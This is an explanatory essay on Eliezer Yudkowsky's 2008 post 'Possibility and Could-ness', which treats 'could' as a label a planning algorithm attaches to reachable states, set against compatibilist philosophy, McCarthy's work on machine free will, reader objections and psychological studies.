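# Yudkowsky's "Possibility and Could-ness": "could" as a label in a planning algorithm

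## "Could have done otherwise" before June 2008

*Possibility and Could-ness* is an essay on free will that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 14 June 2008. Yudkowsky proposed that the word "could", in sentences such as "I could have done otherwise", expresses the result of a search. A mind that plans looks for actions that would lead to various outcomes, and once it finds a way to reach one, that outcome feels like something it could bring about. A completely deterministic machine can carry out such a search. If Yudkowsky is right, learning that the world is deterministic is no reason to think that one's feeling of having options was a mistake.

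The essay joined a very old dispute. Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. It does not follow that anyone could predict the future in practice, or that people's thoughts make no difference to what they do. But many people have felt that determinism leaves no room for freedom, and their reasoning fits into three lines:

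1. A person acts freely only if that person could have done otherwise.
2. If determinism is true, nobody could ever have done otherwise.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody ever acts freely.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. The usual argument for the second premise starts with an ordinary action, such as a woman staying at home on Tuesday evening. Under determinism, the state of the world a century before her birth and the laws of nature together settle that she stays in. For her to have gone out, the distant past or the laws would have had to be different, and she has no power over either.

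Compatibilism is the view that free will and determinism can both be true. Some compatibilists dispute the first premise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be to blame for an act even if they could not have done otherwise. Others use an older strategy and dispute the second premise by asking what "could" means.

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore gave the best-known version in his book *Ethics* (1912). Moore observed that he could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning but certainly could not have run two miles in five, though he had done neither. This difference remains even if determinism is true, so in at least one ordinary sense of "could", people could have done things that they did not do. Moore suggested that in this sense "I could have done X" means "I would have done X if I had chosen to". Philosophers call this proposal the conditional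 analysis. It makes the second premise false. Even if the past fixed the woman's choice to stay in, it may still be true that she would have gone out if she had chosen to.

An opponent will answer that this is the wrong sense of "could", and that freedom requires the power to act differently given exactly the same past and laws. The second premise is true in that sense, but the first then needs a defence, because it is no longer obvious that freedom, as people ordinarily talk about it, requires such a strong power. Much of the dispute is about whether any single meaning of "could" makes both premises true.

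Moore saw that it was also difficult to say whether the woman could have *chosen* to go out. Part of his answer was that people call an event possible when nobody can know for certain that it will not happen, and that people can hardly ever know beforehand what they will choose. He was not sure that this was all free will required. Later critics produced counterexamples, such as a person whose phobia prevents them from making the choice.

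### "Can" for a deterministic machine

By the 1960s the question had a practical side, because some researchers wanted to build machines that plan. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) pointed out that people often decide what to do by comparing the results of the actions they can take. An intelligent program would have to do the same, so it would need an exact sense of "can" in which it has alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine".

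McCarthy and Hayes treat the world as a system of finite automata, simple devices that each have an internal state and send signals to one another at every tick of a clock. A device's next state depends only on its present state and the signals that reach it, so if nothing enters from outside, the starting states determine the whole history. To define what one device, *p*, can do, they replace the signals it sends to the rest of the system with outside inputs that can be set freely. Then *p* can bring about a condition π from a starting situation *s* if some sequence of these inputs eventually puts the system into a state where π holds. They write this as can(*p*, π, *s*).

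They gave an example with three devices, all starting in state 0. At each tick, the second device adds the first device's signal and twice the third device's signal to its own state. The first device sends a 2 at the first tick and a 1 at every tick after that. The third always sends 0. So the second device passes through states 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and is never in state 1.

If we cut the first device's line, however, and send a 1 at the first tick instead of the 2, the second device goes to state 1. The first device therefore *can* put the second in state 1, although it never will. If we cut the third device's line instead, the first device still sends its initial 2, which moves the second device past state 1. The second device cannot go back down, so the third device cannot put it in state 1. This is Moore's contrast between the mile and the two miles, except that arithmetic establishes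 it here, whereas Moore had to rely on the reader's sense of English usage.

McCarthy and Hayes argued that a program should use this notion when it deliberates because its output depends on reasoning it has not yet finished. It is therefore appropriate for the program to treat as possible anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve.

The definition lets the user choose where to cut. If the cut comes at a person's joints, the person can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would achieve that. If it comes further in, where nerve signals reach the muscles, the person cannot jump over the building, but anybody can ride a unicycle. If it comes still further in, at an imagined "organ of will" that sends decisions to the part of the brain that holds factual knowledge, a man who does not know the President's private telephone number cannot dial it. McCarthy and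 Hayes thought that each of these notions had its uses and that nobody should look for a single best one. They also noticed that if the notion is narrowed far enough, a person can do only what that person actually does, and the word "can" adds nothing. That limiting notion looks very much like the one required by the second premise of the argument from determinism.

The cut also presupposes a way of dividing the world into parts. McCarthy and Hayes imagined a Martian who looks at a room full of people and groups all the heads into one device and all the bodies into another. The Martian would reach different conclusions from ours about what each thing can do. McCarthy and Hayes replied that very few systems split into parts that exchange only a few signals, so a system that splits neatly in one way is very unlikely to split neatly in a second way. They concluded that the everyday division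 into separate people and things is almost certainly privileged, but they only sketched this counting argument and did not work it out.

Three decades later, McCarthy returned to the subject in *Free Will – Even for Robots* (2000), where he separated having choices from being aware of having them. An agent in a given situation can achieve some set of outcomes, and in the most important case that set depends only on the agent's place in the world. Knowing about the set requires more machinery. An ordinary chess program generates its legal moves and scores them one at a time, but it never considers the set of moves as a whole. A human player does, and can notice that a position is cramped because it offers few moves that are not disastrous. The paper's motto, "I can, but I won't", comes from Sarah McCarthy, aged four. John McCarthy took it as evidence that free will does not require a very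 complex system, and he expressed the idea in a few lines of logic: an action is possible, a better one is available, so the agent will not do the first.

In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002, revised until 2005), McCarthy explained the feeling of freedom by splitting decision-making into two stages. In the first, the agent uses a theory that lists the available actions and their results but does not specify which action will occur, so the theory alone is non-deterministic. In the second, a fixed rule selects the action whose result the agent prefers. McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who prefers more money and can get two million dollars by one action or one million by another. The list of results leaves both actions open, but together with the rule of choice it implies that John takes the two million. On this account, the sensation of free will arises because the agent can introspect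 on the stage at which it has identified its options but not yet ranked them.

This makes free will depend on how a system works internally. A noughts-and-crosses program has it if it compares the consequences of its moves, but not if it plays identically by looking up each position in a table. McCarthy doubted that most animals have free will, and proposed a test for apes. A prize bounces off six baffles and lands with either the ape or its rival. Each baffle can be set in one of two ways, so there are 64 arrangements. If an ape that had practised on 32 of them could handle the rest without further trial and error, one could reasonably conclude that it was working out consequences.

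Yudkowsky's 2008 account is very close to McCarthy's. Both describe a deterministic process that has to represent several actions as available before it can select one, and both trace the feeling of freedom to that representation. They differ over what makes it true that an agent can do something. For McCarthy, it is a fact about the agent's position in the world, so a player can make a winning move even if she has overlooked it. Yudkowsky ties "could" to the label that a planner attaches to a state after finding a way to reach it, and an overlooked move has no such label.

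McCarthy also described a case that falls somewhere between the two. Someone reads in a newspaper chess column that there is mate in three, so he knows that he could give mate but does not yet see how. McCarthy's aim was to build more useful robots, and he declined to console anyone who found determinism distressing, while Yudkowsky wanted to explain why people argue about free will at all. *Possibility and Could-ness* does not refer to McCarthy. Textbooks covered simple planning programs by 2008, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Yudkowsky borrowed from him.

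### Dissolving the question

In *Free will*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1997) offered what he called a cognitive analysis. He suggested that people imagine determinism as an outcome written down in advance, in something like the Book of God, with their thoughts forced to match it. The script would then be the real cause of their misdeeds, and they could not be to blame. But a deterministic brain contains no separate script. The person's own thoughts produce the outcome, or as Yudkowsky put it, "WE are the writing." The message is a fairly conventional defence of compatibilism, except that half of it concerns the mental picture that makes incompatibilism attractive.

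By early 2008 Yudkowsky had turned that half into a method. In *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, posted on 11 February, he considered whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. One side uses "sound" to mean vibrations in the air and the other uses it to mean an experience in someone's head, so they don't disagree about anything either could observe. He asked why there still seems to be something to settle.

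His explanation used an invented category, the "blegg", whose members are blue, egg-shaped and furry, among other things. Suppose the brain classifies objects with a network in which a central unit stands for the category and the units around it stand for the properties. *Seq Rerun How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, a later LessWrong summary, explains that a person may know all of an object's properties and still feel that there is a question left about whether it is a blegg. That feeling is how the central unit's activity feels to that person.

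In March, Yudkowsky's *Dissolving the Question* applied the lesson to philosophy in general. Some philosophers argue that we have free will, and some that we don't. More careful ones define their terms first, and others conclude that the notion is contradictory or meaningless. Yudkowsky objected that even a correct verdict of any of these kinds does not explain the psychological fact that people think they have free will, or what goes on in their heads when they think it.

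Yudkowsky also did not accept an explanation of why evolution might have favoured the belief, for instance that hopeful hunter-gatherers had more children. Such an explanation gives a reason for the illusion to exist but does not describe how a brain produces it. He asked for an account of the mental process in steps that are not themselves confusing. He thought that someone who had such an account would no longer feel that a question remained open, and he called this dissolving the question.

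He then gave readers free will as a homework exercise. They were to "write a stack trace of the internal algorithms of the human mind" as those algorithms produce the intuitions behind the debate, rather than argue about whether free will exists, is compatible with determinism or makes sense as a concept. A stack trace lists the functions that a program was in the middle of running at a given moment, each with the function that called it. Programmers mostly use one to find out how a program arrived at an error.

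The disappearance of confusion cannot prove an explanation correct, because people can feel they have finished when they have not, as Yudkowsky granted. An algorithm that would produce the intuition also may not be the one that human brains run. Yudkowsky called his own network diagram a metaphor and said that real neurobiology was surely far more complicated. Whether people's sense of "could" comes from a planning process is a question for psychology.

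According to LessWrong's page on free will, Yudkowsky at first meant to leave the exercise to his readers but later found he had to write out the solution himself. He began in June with three preparatory posts.

In *Thou Art Physics* (6 June), Yudkowsky argued that people picture "me" and "physics" as rival causes of the future, and so conclude that they can't control anything physics determines. He replied that a person is part of physics, much as fingers are part of a hand, and nobody asks whether the hand or the fingers picked up the cup. He called his position "Requiredism" because he held that choice and control *require* a lawful world. In utter chaos, he argued, nobody could bring about anything they wanted.

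*Timeless Control* (7 June) addresses the idea that the future was settled before anyone chose. Yudkowsky answered that physics fixes a whole history, in which choices cause what comes after them, so it is still true that if you had not dropped the glass, the water would not have spilled. He ended by saying that he would discuss the word "could" next, and hinted that readers who knew a certain simple algorithm from artificial intelligence would find the answer more easily.

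In *Causality and Moral Responsibility* (13 June), Yudkowsky started from the calculator, which really does add even though it does so deterministically and by design. He then imagined two slightly different versions of a man called John outside a burning orphanage. Both were torn between fear and duty, but one ran away and the other went in and brought out a toddler. Yudkowsky saw no reason why determinism should make the first less of a coward or the second less of a hero, since each man's own agonizing determined what he did. He had not yet explained what it would mean to tell the John who ran that he could have gone in.

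## The June 2008 post: "could" as a label in a search

Yudkowsky opened *Possibility and Could-ness* by explaining why he had to discuss the word "could". He planned to write about artificial intelligence later, and he expected someone to object that a machine can't make choices because it couldn't have done anything other than what it did. If determinism is true, the same objection applies to people. A man who has rescued a toddler from a burning orphanage might say that he could have decided not to, and Yudkowsky wanted to know what that means.

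### Describing "could" without its synonyms

Yudkowsky challenged readers to explain "could" without using that word or related ones, including "can", "possible", "able", "choose", "decide" and "alternative". He had introduced this exercise earlier in the year. LessWrong's *Less Wrong/2008 Articles/Summaries* says that when a word causes trouble, one should drop it and its synonyms and describe the thing itself.

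It is easy to check whether there are three apples on a table. It is much harder to say how a world with three apples where there *could* be four differs from one with three apples where there could *not* be four. Yudkowsky thought it harder still if the world contains only apples and tables, and nobody to act. He took this as a clue that "could" belongs to people's picture of the world and not directly to the world.

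One reader, Tom McCabe, replied that the tables obviously differ if the second is wired to ten kilograms of explosive that any extra weight will set off. That physical difference is real, but it concerns what would happen if somebody added an apple, and nobody has added one to either table. Yudkowsky's account relies on such facts about what leads to what, and is meant to explain why a mind collects them and expresses them with the word "could".

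### Forward chaining

His explanation starts from simple planning programs, which were among the first artificial intelligence systems. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) describes the standard model. It has a finite set of states, including one starting state and at least one goal, and a set of actions. A rule gives at most one resulting state for any state and action, so nothing happens by chance. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute developed an early planner of this type, STRIPS, in 1971. It worked out plans for a robot called Shakey.

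Forward chaining is one way to find a plan. The program begins at the starting state and builds a collection of the states it has found a way to reach, labeling each one "reachable". The term is standard in planning, and course slides such as *The Forward State Space* (2019) use it the same way.

Suppose that someone at home wants to get to a museum. From home, a bus goes to the station and a bicycle ride leads to the park. From the station, a train goes to the museum. Nothing useful leaves from the park. The labels then spread as follows:

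| Stage | States with the label "reachable" |
| --- | --- |
| Before the first pass | home |
| After the first pass | home, station, park |
| After the second pass | home, station, park, museum |

In the first pass, the program tries every action available at home and labels the results. In the second, it does the same from the station and the park. The train from the station leads to the museum, so the program has found a plan but still has to recover the steps. LaValle (2020), in *General Forward Search*, describes the usual method, which is to store with each new state a pointer to the state it came from. The pointers lead from the museum back to the station and then home, which gives the plan "bus, train".

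The program returns "bus, train" on every run and never sends anyone to the park, yet it gives the park the same label as the station, by the same rule. After the first pass, it has found a way to each place but has not yet checked whether either is useful. If it could represent only the places on its final route, it would need that route before it started searching.

The labels also stop the search from looping. If the bus runs in both directions, a program with no record of where it has been could shuttle between home and the station forever. *Searching for Feasible Plans* explains that, with such a record, a systematic search of a finite map eventually visits every reachable state. If the goal is not among them, the program can correctly report that no plan exists.

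Not every planner would label the park. A program that works backward from the museum finds the station, then home, and stops without considering the bicycle. Yudkowsky acknowledged that planning can work this way. His account requires only that human brains do something like forward chaining when they weigh options. His evidence was a familiar experience rather than an experiment. He suggested that someone who studies a maze and picks out the points they know how to reach has already felt the label from the inside, as "I can get there."

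### How states gain the label, and how they lose it

Reachability carries over a chain of steps, as in Yudkowsky's example of a drive in California. If you know the way from San Jose to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley, you have a route for the whole trip, though perhaps not the shortest. You can find this out without leaving home, and you can know that you could go to San Francisco whenever you liked while you work out whether going there would get you closer to your goal.

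Primitive actions are those the planner treats as available from the outset, and it derives what else it can do from them. For example, if you can throw a rock, and a thrown rock will break the window, then you can break the window. Yudkowsky warned readers not to explain the first step, being able to throw the rock, by how that ability feels, since that feeling was what he was trying to explain. A planner has to start with some actions already labelled, or it would have nothing to search through.

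An action may still depend on circumstances. In an example from Aiello and Georgievski, a person locked in at home cannot open the door until she has picked up the keys, so the plan is to get the keys, open the door and leave. In *Forward Planning*, part of a textbook on artificial intelligence, a link from one state to another means that the action "is possible" in the first state. Whoever writes the list of actions and their conditions supplies this information, so the planner does not have to work it out.

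When a reader complained that "reachable" contains the forbidden "able", Yudkowsky restated the procedure with a nonsense word. The procedure first labels every action "fizzbin", then gives the same label to whatever reliably follows from anything that has it, keeping track of the actions along the way. If the goal gets the label, the procedure outputs the actions that led there. A computer can do this without any notion of possibility. Yudkowsky argued that humans use "could" for what such a computation feels like from the inside.

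People are also good at ruling out many states at once. Yudkowsky showed three boards, each with one cell missing and 24 cells left, and asked which ones 12 dominoes could cover. Trying arrangements on the first board would take a long time and fail. It is quicker to colour the cells alternately grey and yellow. Every domino must cover one cell of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover a board unless it has equal numbers of grey and yellow cells, as only the third board does.

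A five-by-five square has 13 cells of one colour and 12 of the other. Removing one of the 13 leaves 12 of each, but removing one of the 12 leaves 13 and 11, which no arrangement of dominoes can cover. The colouring shows that any time spent on the first two boards is wasted, though it does not by itself solve the third. Yudkowsky noted that the planning programs of the day did not do this kind of abstract reasoning well.

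Physics can rule states out in the same way. For example, one can prove from classical mechanics that no collection of gears will turn a car's wheels for ever without fuel. An inventor who learns that this is physically impossible learns that no plan will achieve it, and can skip every such design and work on better batteries.

### From "determined" to "impossible"

Yudkowsky thought the trouble over free will begins with the brain's instinctive planning algorithm. He proposed that this algorithm has one label for states the person knows how to reach and another for states it has ruled out. When people hear that the world is deterministic, they translate this as "all actions except one are impossible", which sounds like an instruction to rule out the others. But their planning algorithm still labels several actions as reachable, so physics seems to contradict their feeling that they are free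 to take any of them.

The journey to the museum shows what is wrong with the translation. Nobody will ever build the perpetual motion machine, because no series of actions leads to it. The program will never send anyone to the park either, even though the road is open and the bicycle works. The program should drop the park from its search if the road closes, but not merely because a programmer reports that it always recommends the bus, since the program arrives at that recommendation by searching through the routes.

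Yudkowsky argued that people miss this difference because the contents of a mental search "feel like the way the world is". Someone whose brain has laid out several possible futures will think that those possibilities exist in the world, and that determinism would rule them out.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes called this kind of mistake the mind projection fallacy and applied the idea to probability. In *Probability Theory as Logic*, he argued that probabilities express logical inferences about individual cases and need not correspond to any physical influence. Yudkowsky had defended the same view in an earlier post, *Probability is in the Mind*. If you know that a coin is biased but not which way, it is reasonable to give heads a probability of one half before you see the result of a toss, even though a biased coin does not tend to land heads half the time. A sharp-eyed robot watching a coin-flipping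 machine might predict each toss with 90 percent accuracy. You and the robot would assign different probabilities because you have different information, and there is no further "real" probability in the coin.

Yudkowsky concluded that possibility, like probability, is in the mind. It differs somewhat from probability because the label "reachable" reflects knowledge of a route, which a decision doesn't erase. A traveller who has decided to take the train still knows how to cycle to the park, whereas a probability of one half reflects ignorance and disappears once you look at the coin.

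The label can also be wrong. If the bicycle has a flat tyre, the traveller was mistaken to think she could cycle anywhere. One commenter observed that people sometimes label a state as reachable when it is physically impossible to reach, and that many accidents happen this way. So possibility in this sense is in the mind, but whether the label is correct depends on the world.

### "If I wanted"

Yudkowsky advised his readers to expand "I could achieve X" into "I could reach state X by taking action Y, if I wanted". The label covers only what would follow from an action. Whether the agent takes the action depends on its preferences, which the algorithm applies at a later stage. This is close to Moore's conditional analysis, and a reader who had taken a class on free will told Yudkowsky that his position was almost exactly classical compatibilism. Yudkowsky also argued that minds would form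 such conditional thoughts because a planner has to produce them to reach a decision.

Yudkowsky's main example was a man at the edge of a cliff who has no wish to die. The man could jump, if he wanted to. It may also be physically impossible that he will jump, because physics fixes what his brain does and his brain will never choose it. The obstacle need not be something simple, such as a fence, and may be a very complicated fact about his brain. Yudkowsky accepted both statements, and even suggested that "could" might always be relative to the agent who would take the action. Then it would be true that the man could jump off the cliff and that he cannot possibly hit the ground. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounds odd and that anyone who adopted the definition would have to be very careful to use it consistently.

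The same reasoning applies to John, who ran away from the burning orphanage. Running in was one of the actions available to him, and it would have led to a rescue. In this sense he could have gone in, although physics determined that he would not choose to. In the comments, Yudkowsky insisted that a person can truthfully say "I could have chosen differently" even if it was physically impossible to do so, because this is "a different sense of 'could'".

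Someone who thinks freedom requires the power to act differently given exactly the same past will reply that John still lacked that power. Yudkowsky would agree, but he disputes that the feeling of having options was ever a perception of it, since a planner would have a counterpart of that feeling whether or not it had that power.

He also distinguished this "could" from one that expresses probability, which is easily confused with it. "I could have a heart attack at any time" means that there is at least a small probability of one. "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to" means that the speaker knows some action that would cause one. Most people can truthfully say the first but not the second. The man on the cliff is in nearly the opposite position, because he knows how to jump but there is almost no chance that he will.

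The two senses feel alike because they usually go together while someone is deciding. A person who is still considering an action will give it at least a small probability.

### Why the answer is not available in advance

That raises the question of why a deterministic agent should be uncertain about its own decision at all. Yudkowsky answered by setting out what a simple decision algorithm has to compute:

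1. If the output of this algorithm were action A, state X would follow.
2. If the output of this algorithm were action B, state Y would follow.
3. Y is preferable to X.
4. So the output is B.

Yudkowsky took "I could do either X or Y" to mean the first two lines. The algorithm will have only one output, so at least one of these lines starts from a false assumption. But the algorithm can't determine which until it reaches the end, because the answer depends on a comparison it has not yet made. In the comments, he indicated how a program can work out the consequences of an action it will never take. It needs a model of the world made up of separate parts, so that it can set one part to a chosen value by fiat and calculate what would probably follow. Decision theorists later tried to specify how this should work when the chosen value is the program's own output.

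An outsider might know the answer earlier, perhaps from running an identical program the day before, but that program also had to make the comparison. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody can write a decision algorithm that works by directly giving the only output it can possibly give. Taken literally, this is too strong, because McCarthy's noughts-and-crosses program does exactly that by looking up its moves in a table. But whoever fills in the table has to compare moves, unless they already have the answers from somewhere else.

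People likewise must go through a stage of not knowing what they will decide. Yudkowsky writes in both posts that "a blank map does not correspond to a blank territory," meaning here that people's ignorance of their decision does not imply that physics is undecided.

### "The Ultimate Source"

Yudkowsky posted a sequel, *The Ultimate Source*, the next day, 15 June 2008. It discusses some philosophers' view that you have free will only if you are the *ultimate* source of your decisions. On this view, a decision that comes from your own thoughts and feelings is still not free if something in your past, such as the initial condition of your brain, fully determined it.

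Suppose a rescuer would have stayed outside the orphanage if his parents had not taught him to help others. Yudkowsky denied that the parents therefore made the decision. If they had raised him differently, a different person would have stood in front of the fire. If a different upbringing had somehow produced exactly the same brain, the action would have been the same. Events also do not have a single true cause. For example, a large enough asteroid would have prevented the assassination of John F. Kennedy if it had hit Lee Harvey Oswald in time. The rescuer's upbringing and his decision can both be causes of the rescue.

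Yudkowsky also tried to explain why people believe in a chooser separate from all their motives. The rescuer may notice that his pity for the children did not force him to go in, because he would have ignored it if he had needed to run next door and prevent a nuclear war. He can say the same of every other motive he examines, since his planning always labels acting against it as reachable. It then seems that some further self must have allowed the pity to win. But the motives may determine the choice together even if none of them could alone, just as neurons together control choices although no single neuron can control one against the opposition of all the others.

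To be the ultimate source of his actions, a person would have to write his own past without being influenced by it, as a novelist invents a character's life. Yudkowsky thought that even a time machine would not make this possible. A woman who went back in time, built herself out of atoms and supervised her own childhood would still be acting on a personality that her childhood had given her.

Some philosophers would conclude that nobody has free will, and others that free will does not require so much. Yudkowsky thought it better to ask when people feel free and when they don't. He traced the feeling to two conditions: the person does not yet know which decision they will make, and their planning algorithm labels the options as reachable. A prisoner who wants to walk out of his cell lacks the second, because he knows of no action that would get him through the door. Someone whose decision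 is overwhelmingly forced lacks the first, because they never feel uncertain about which option to take, even though the others may still be reachable. The man on the cliff is presumably in that position.

Understood this way, the feeling is usually accurate. Yudkowsky was happy to say that he had free will, as long as he was out of jail, uncertain what he would decide, and living in a lawful universe that had given him the emotions and morals to decide with. But he generally avoided the phrase because other people would not know he had redefined it.

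## Objections since 2008, and evidence from psychology

Much of the best criticism of *Possibility and Could-ness* is in its comments. The most persistent critic was a reader called Joseph Knecht, who thought Yudkowsky had promised to explain possibility but then used the concept in his explanation.

### Is the account circular?

Yudkowsky easily answered Knecht's complaint about the word "reachable" by renaming the label "fizzbin". Knecht then raised the harder objection that, whatever we call the label, the algorithm still sorts states into those it is possible to get to and those it is not, so it still relies on possibility. If we explain that possibility by a further search, the same question comes up again. The chain of explanations has to end somewhere, and Knecht thought that whatever it ends in must be what possibility really is.

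Another commenter, Nick Tarleton, answered that the algorithm only sorts states into those it labels and those it doesn't. This seems right, since a program that plans the trip to the museum needs only a list of actions and a table of where each one leads, and never has to check whether anything is possible. Yudkowsky compared this to explaining "number" with a rule for moving pebbles in and out of a bucket as sheep leave the fold and return. The rule doesn't mention numbers. Knecht agreed that a pebble story of this kind properly explains whole numbers, but did not accept that the planner was a parallel case.

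His worry has more force if we ask where the table comes from. Yudkowsky granted that the labelling needs "surgery" on a causal model, which means setting one part of the model by fiat and working out what follows. But the model is correct only if the same results *would* follow when somebody actually intervened. Yudkowsky has therefore explained "could" partly in terms of "would". This still explains how a mind comes to think "could", but it will disappoint anyone who hoped to do without notions like "would" entirely.

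Other readers objected to the post's opening challenge to say what arrangement of quarks corresponds to three apples where there could be four. A commenter called James replied that nobody thinks possibility is a state of the world. He compared the challenge to asking people who believe in musical scales which note corresponds to C major. TheAncientGeek later added that a snapshot of the world doesn't show that anything is necessary either, since possibility and necessity both depend on rules for how one state leads to the next. If the lack of a matching quark arrangement proves that possibility is in the mind, it proves the same about determinism. This is a good objection to the challenge, but the explanation of "could" in terms of planning doesn't depend on the challenge.

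### "If I wanted" and "if 1 = 2"

Knecht also attacked the phrase "if I wanted". Under determinism, he argued, a person who did not want to do something could not have wanted to, just as 1 could not have equalled 2. In elementary logic, an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true whatever the second half is. On that reading, "the man on the cliff would fall if he wanted to jump" is true, but so is "he would float if he wanted to jump".

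Yudkowsky replied that the only difference is that we can see at once that 1 is not 2, but we don't know which decision is the real one until we make it.

That reply is too weak. The man on the cliff may know that he won't jump, but it is still true that he would fall if he did, and false that he would float. John has already run away from the orphanage, so he knows what he decided, but he can still say that he could have gone in. Not knowing what they will decide may explain why people have to consider several options, but it doesn't explain why some statements about the options they reject are true and others are false.

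Tarleton gave a better answer in the same thread. We can coherently imagine someone just like Knecht except that he doesn't want to save children from burning orphanages, but we can't imagine 1 being equal to 2 that way. A different wish involves no contradiction, and even in a deterministic world the laws of nature rule it out only in combination with a particular past.

Yudkowsky could also have appealed to surgery on a causal model. If we set the man's decision to "jump" and leave gravity unchanged, he falls in the model. A model of the cliff has no part we could set to make 1 equal 2. This answers Knecht's objection for people, who don't have a complete description of themselves. It is less clear how to handle a program that can read its own code, because the output of that code is a mathematical fact. Decision theorists have worked on that problem ever since.

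### Does a slower algorithm have more options?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that our brains never consider many of the things we regard as possible, such as jumping off a cliff while wearing a clown suit. If a person's options are the states their algorithm examines, a slow program that examines every state has more options than a fast, clever one that examines very few. Aaronson suggested that Yudkowsky should talk about the space of states itself, which doesn't depend on how anyone searches it. Yudkowsky did not reply to him in the discussion of *Possibility and Could-ness*.

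In the example of the trip to the museum, a program that searches forward from home labels the park as reachable, while one that searches backward from the museum never labels it. Both have the same bicycle and road, so it would be strange to say that only the first could have gone to the park.

One could repair the account by saying that an agent could reach a state if its planner *would* label that state when queried about it. Given the park as its goal, the backward planner immediately finds the bicycle. The repair also fits ordinary experience, since the clown suit probably didn't feel like an option to anybody until Aaronson mentioned it. But what a competent planner would find depends mostly on which actions are available and where they lead, so the repaired account is close to McCarthy's, in which what an agent can do is a fact about its place in the world.

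Yudkowsky's explanation of the *feeling* survives this. People who search more widely may feel that they have more options, which is not absurd. It is harder to defend the idea that being able to do something consists in having labelled it.

### The red sweets

Robin Z, the reader who recognised the post as classical compatibilism, had once held that view but gave it up after taking a class on free will. The philosopher Keith Lehrer made the best-known argument against the view in *Cans Without Ifs* (1968).

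Suppose someone offers a woman a bowl of small red sweets. She has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind her of drops of blood, and she cannot bring herself to choose one. Nothing is wrong with her arm, so she would take a sweet if she chose to. But since she can't make that choice, it seems plain that she can't take one. "She would if she chose to" is true and "she can" is false, so they don't mean the same thing.

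A commenter on *Solution to the free will homework problem*, a local discussion group's attempt at Yudkowsky's exercise, raised a similar worry. If "Could I have done X?" means "Could I have done X had I wanted to?", we still have to ask "Could I have wanted X?"

The man on the cliff would jump if he wanted to, and the woman would take a sweet if she chose to, but their brains are such that neither ever will. Yudkowsky's account treats the two alike, since stepping forward and reaching for a sweet are both primitive actions. I suspect most people would say that he could jump but she couldn't take the sweet.

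The man and the woman may differ in how they would respond to reasons. The man might well jump if the ground behind him were on fire and there was deep water below, but the woman might refuse a sweet even for a million pounds. In 2008, a commenter called Tiiba similarly suggested asking whether reasons, threats or incentives could persuade a person to act differently, and described a kleptomaniac as a prisoner of his own body. Some later compatibilists have developed the idea much further. It fits well with Yudkowsky's picture but adds to it, because a planner can label an action as reachable without any information about what would make the agent choose it.

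Yudkowsky might reply that he was explaining an intuition, not defining a word. Someone who explains why a stick looks bent in water doesn't have to show that it is bent. This reply would be a fair defence of the psychological part of the post. Lehrer's example might even support that part, because people with phobias often do say "I can't", and perhaps their planners have dropped the action. But Yudkowsky also claimed that "I could jump off the cliff" is *true*, and he told his readers how to understand such sentences. Those claims are open to counterexamples, and without some addition his account gives the wrong answer about the sweets.

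Knecht raised a related case, in which hardware takes control of Yudkowsky's brain so that another person's thoughts run in it and lead to a murder. He asked whether Yudkowsky is to blame if choosing is just a certain process in the brain. Jadagul answered that a takeover this complete would destroy Yudkowsky, leaving nobody to blame but the person who did it. That answer works for the extreme case but is less convincing if the hardware changes only one desire, since the victim is then still there and still plans in the usual way. To say whether he is responsible, we would need a view about which desires count as his own, and the "could" labels don't provide one.

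### Where the options come from

In 2023, readers were still arguing about how much Yudkowsky had solved. One thought he had left out the two difficult parts, which were how a mind generates the options it searches through and why running an algorithm should feel like anything at all. Another credited him with answering his own question of what it could mean to make a decision in a deterministic universe. A chess program, for example, has to treat every legal move as possible before it can settle on one. The rules of chess determine those moves, and the second reader argued that finding out what generates the options in human life is an enormously difficult problem for cognitive science, but not a philosophical one. The first reader replied that nobody should be confident of that without at least a rough sketch of the solution, because people often discover that they are still confused only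 when they try to build something.

The complaint about feeling seems correct but not very damaging. Yudkowsky does not explain why a brain that plans has any experience. He can still explain why people believe and say that they have options, which is enough to explain why they argue about free will.

The objection about options matters more. In Yudkowsky's examples, the possible actions are already listed. A person deciding how to spend a free evening has no such list, and if their brain supplies only a few candidates, much of what they feel able to do is settled before any search begins. Whether this happens is at least partly an empirical question.

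### Does the feeling conflict with determinism?

Introspection is unlikely to show which algorithm is the right one, because more than one would produce the same intuition. *Solution to the free will homework problem* proposes a procedure quite unlike forward chaining. To decide whether something could have happened, the procedure looks for a history that branches off from the real one, ends with that event, and fits everything you know except that the event didn't happen. The paper adds that people don't know exactly how they make decisions, so a history in which you ate something else for breakfast fits what you know, and the procedure answers "yes".

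Experiments on free will have mostly tested instead whether people experience their own freedom as incompatible with determinism. In *Phenomenal Abilities*, Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013) explained determinism to participants, had them make or imagine a choice, and asked whether the feeling of being able to choose either way would have to be mistaken if determinism were true. Participants tended to say that it would, whether the choice was real or imagined, moral or trivial, present or past.

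Yudkowsky would have predicted this result. Although he thought the feeling and determinism were compatible, he expected people to think the two conflict, because he believed that people hear "determined" as "impossible". But the result also fits the view that we directly experience a power to act differently given exactly the same past. To choose between these accounts, we would need to know what the feeling is like before anyone mentions determinism.

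An earlier survey comes closer to that. In *The Phenomenology of Free Will* (2004), Eddy Nahmias and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult decision after which they had told themselves "I could have chosen otherwise", and to pick from a set of answers what they had meant. About 62 percent picked a conditional reading, that they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as their desires or the considerations that came to mind. Yudkowsky would hope for that answer, but about 35 percent said that they could have chosen otherwise even if everything had been exactly the same. People's answers about what they meant may also not be a good guide to how the decision felt.

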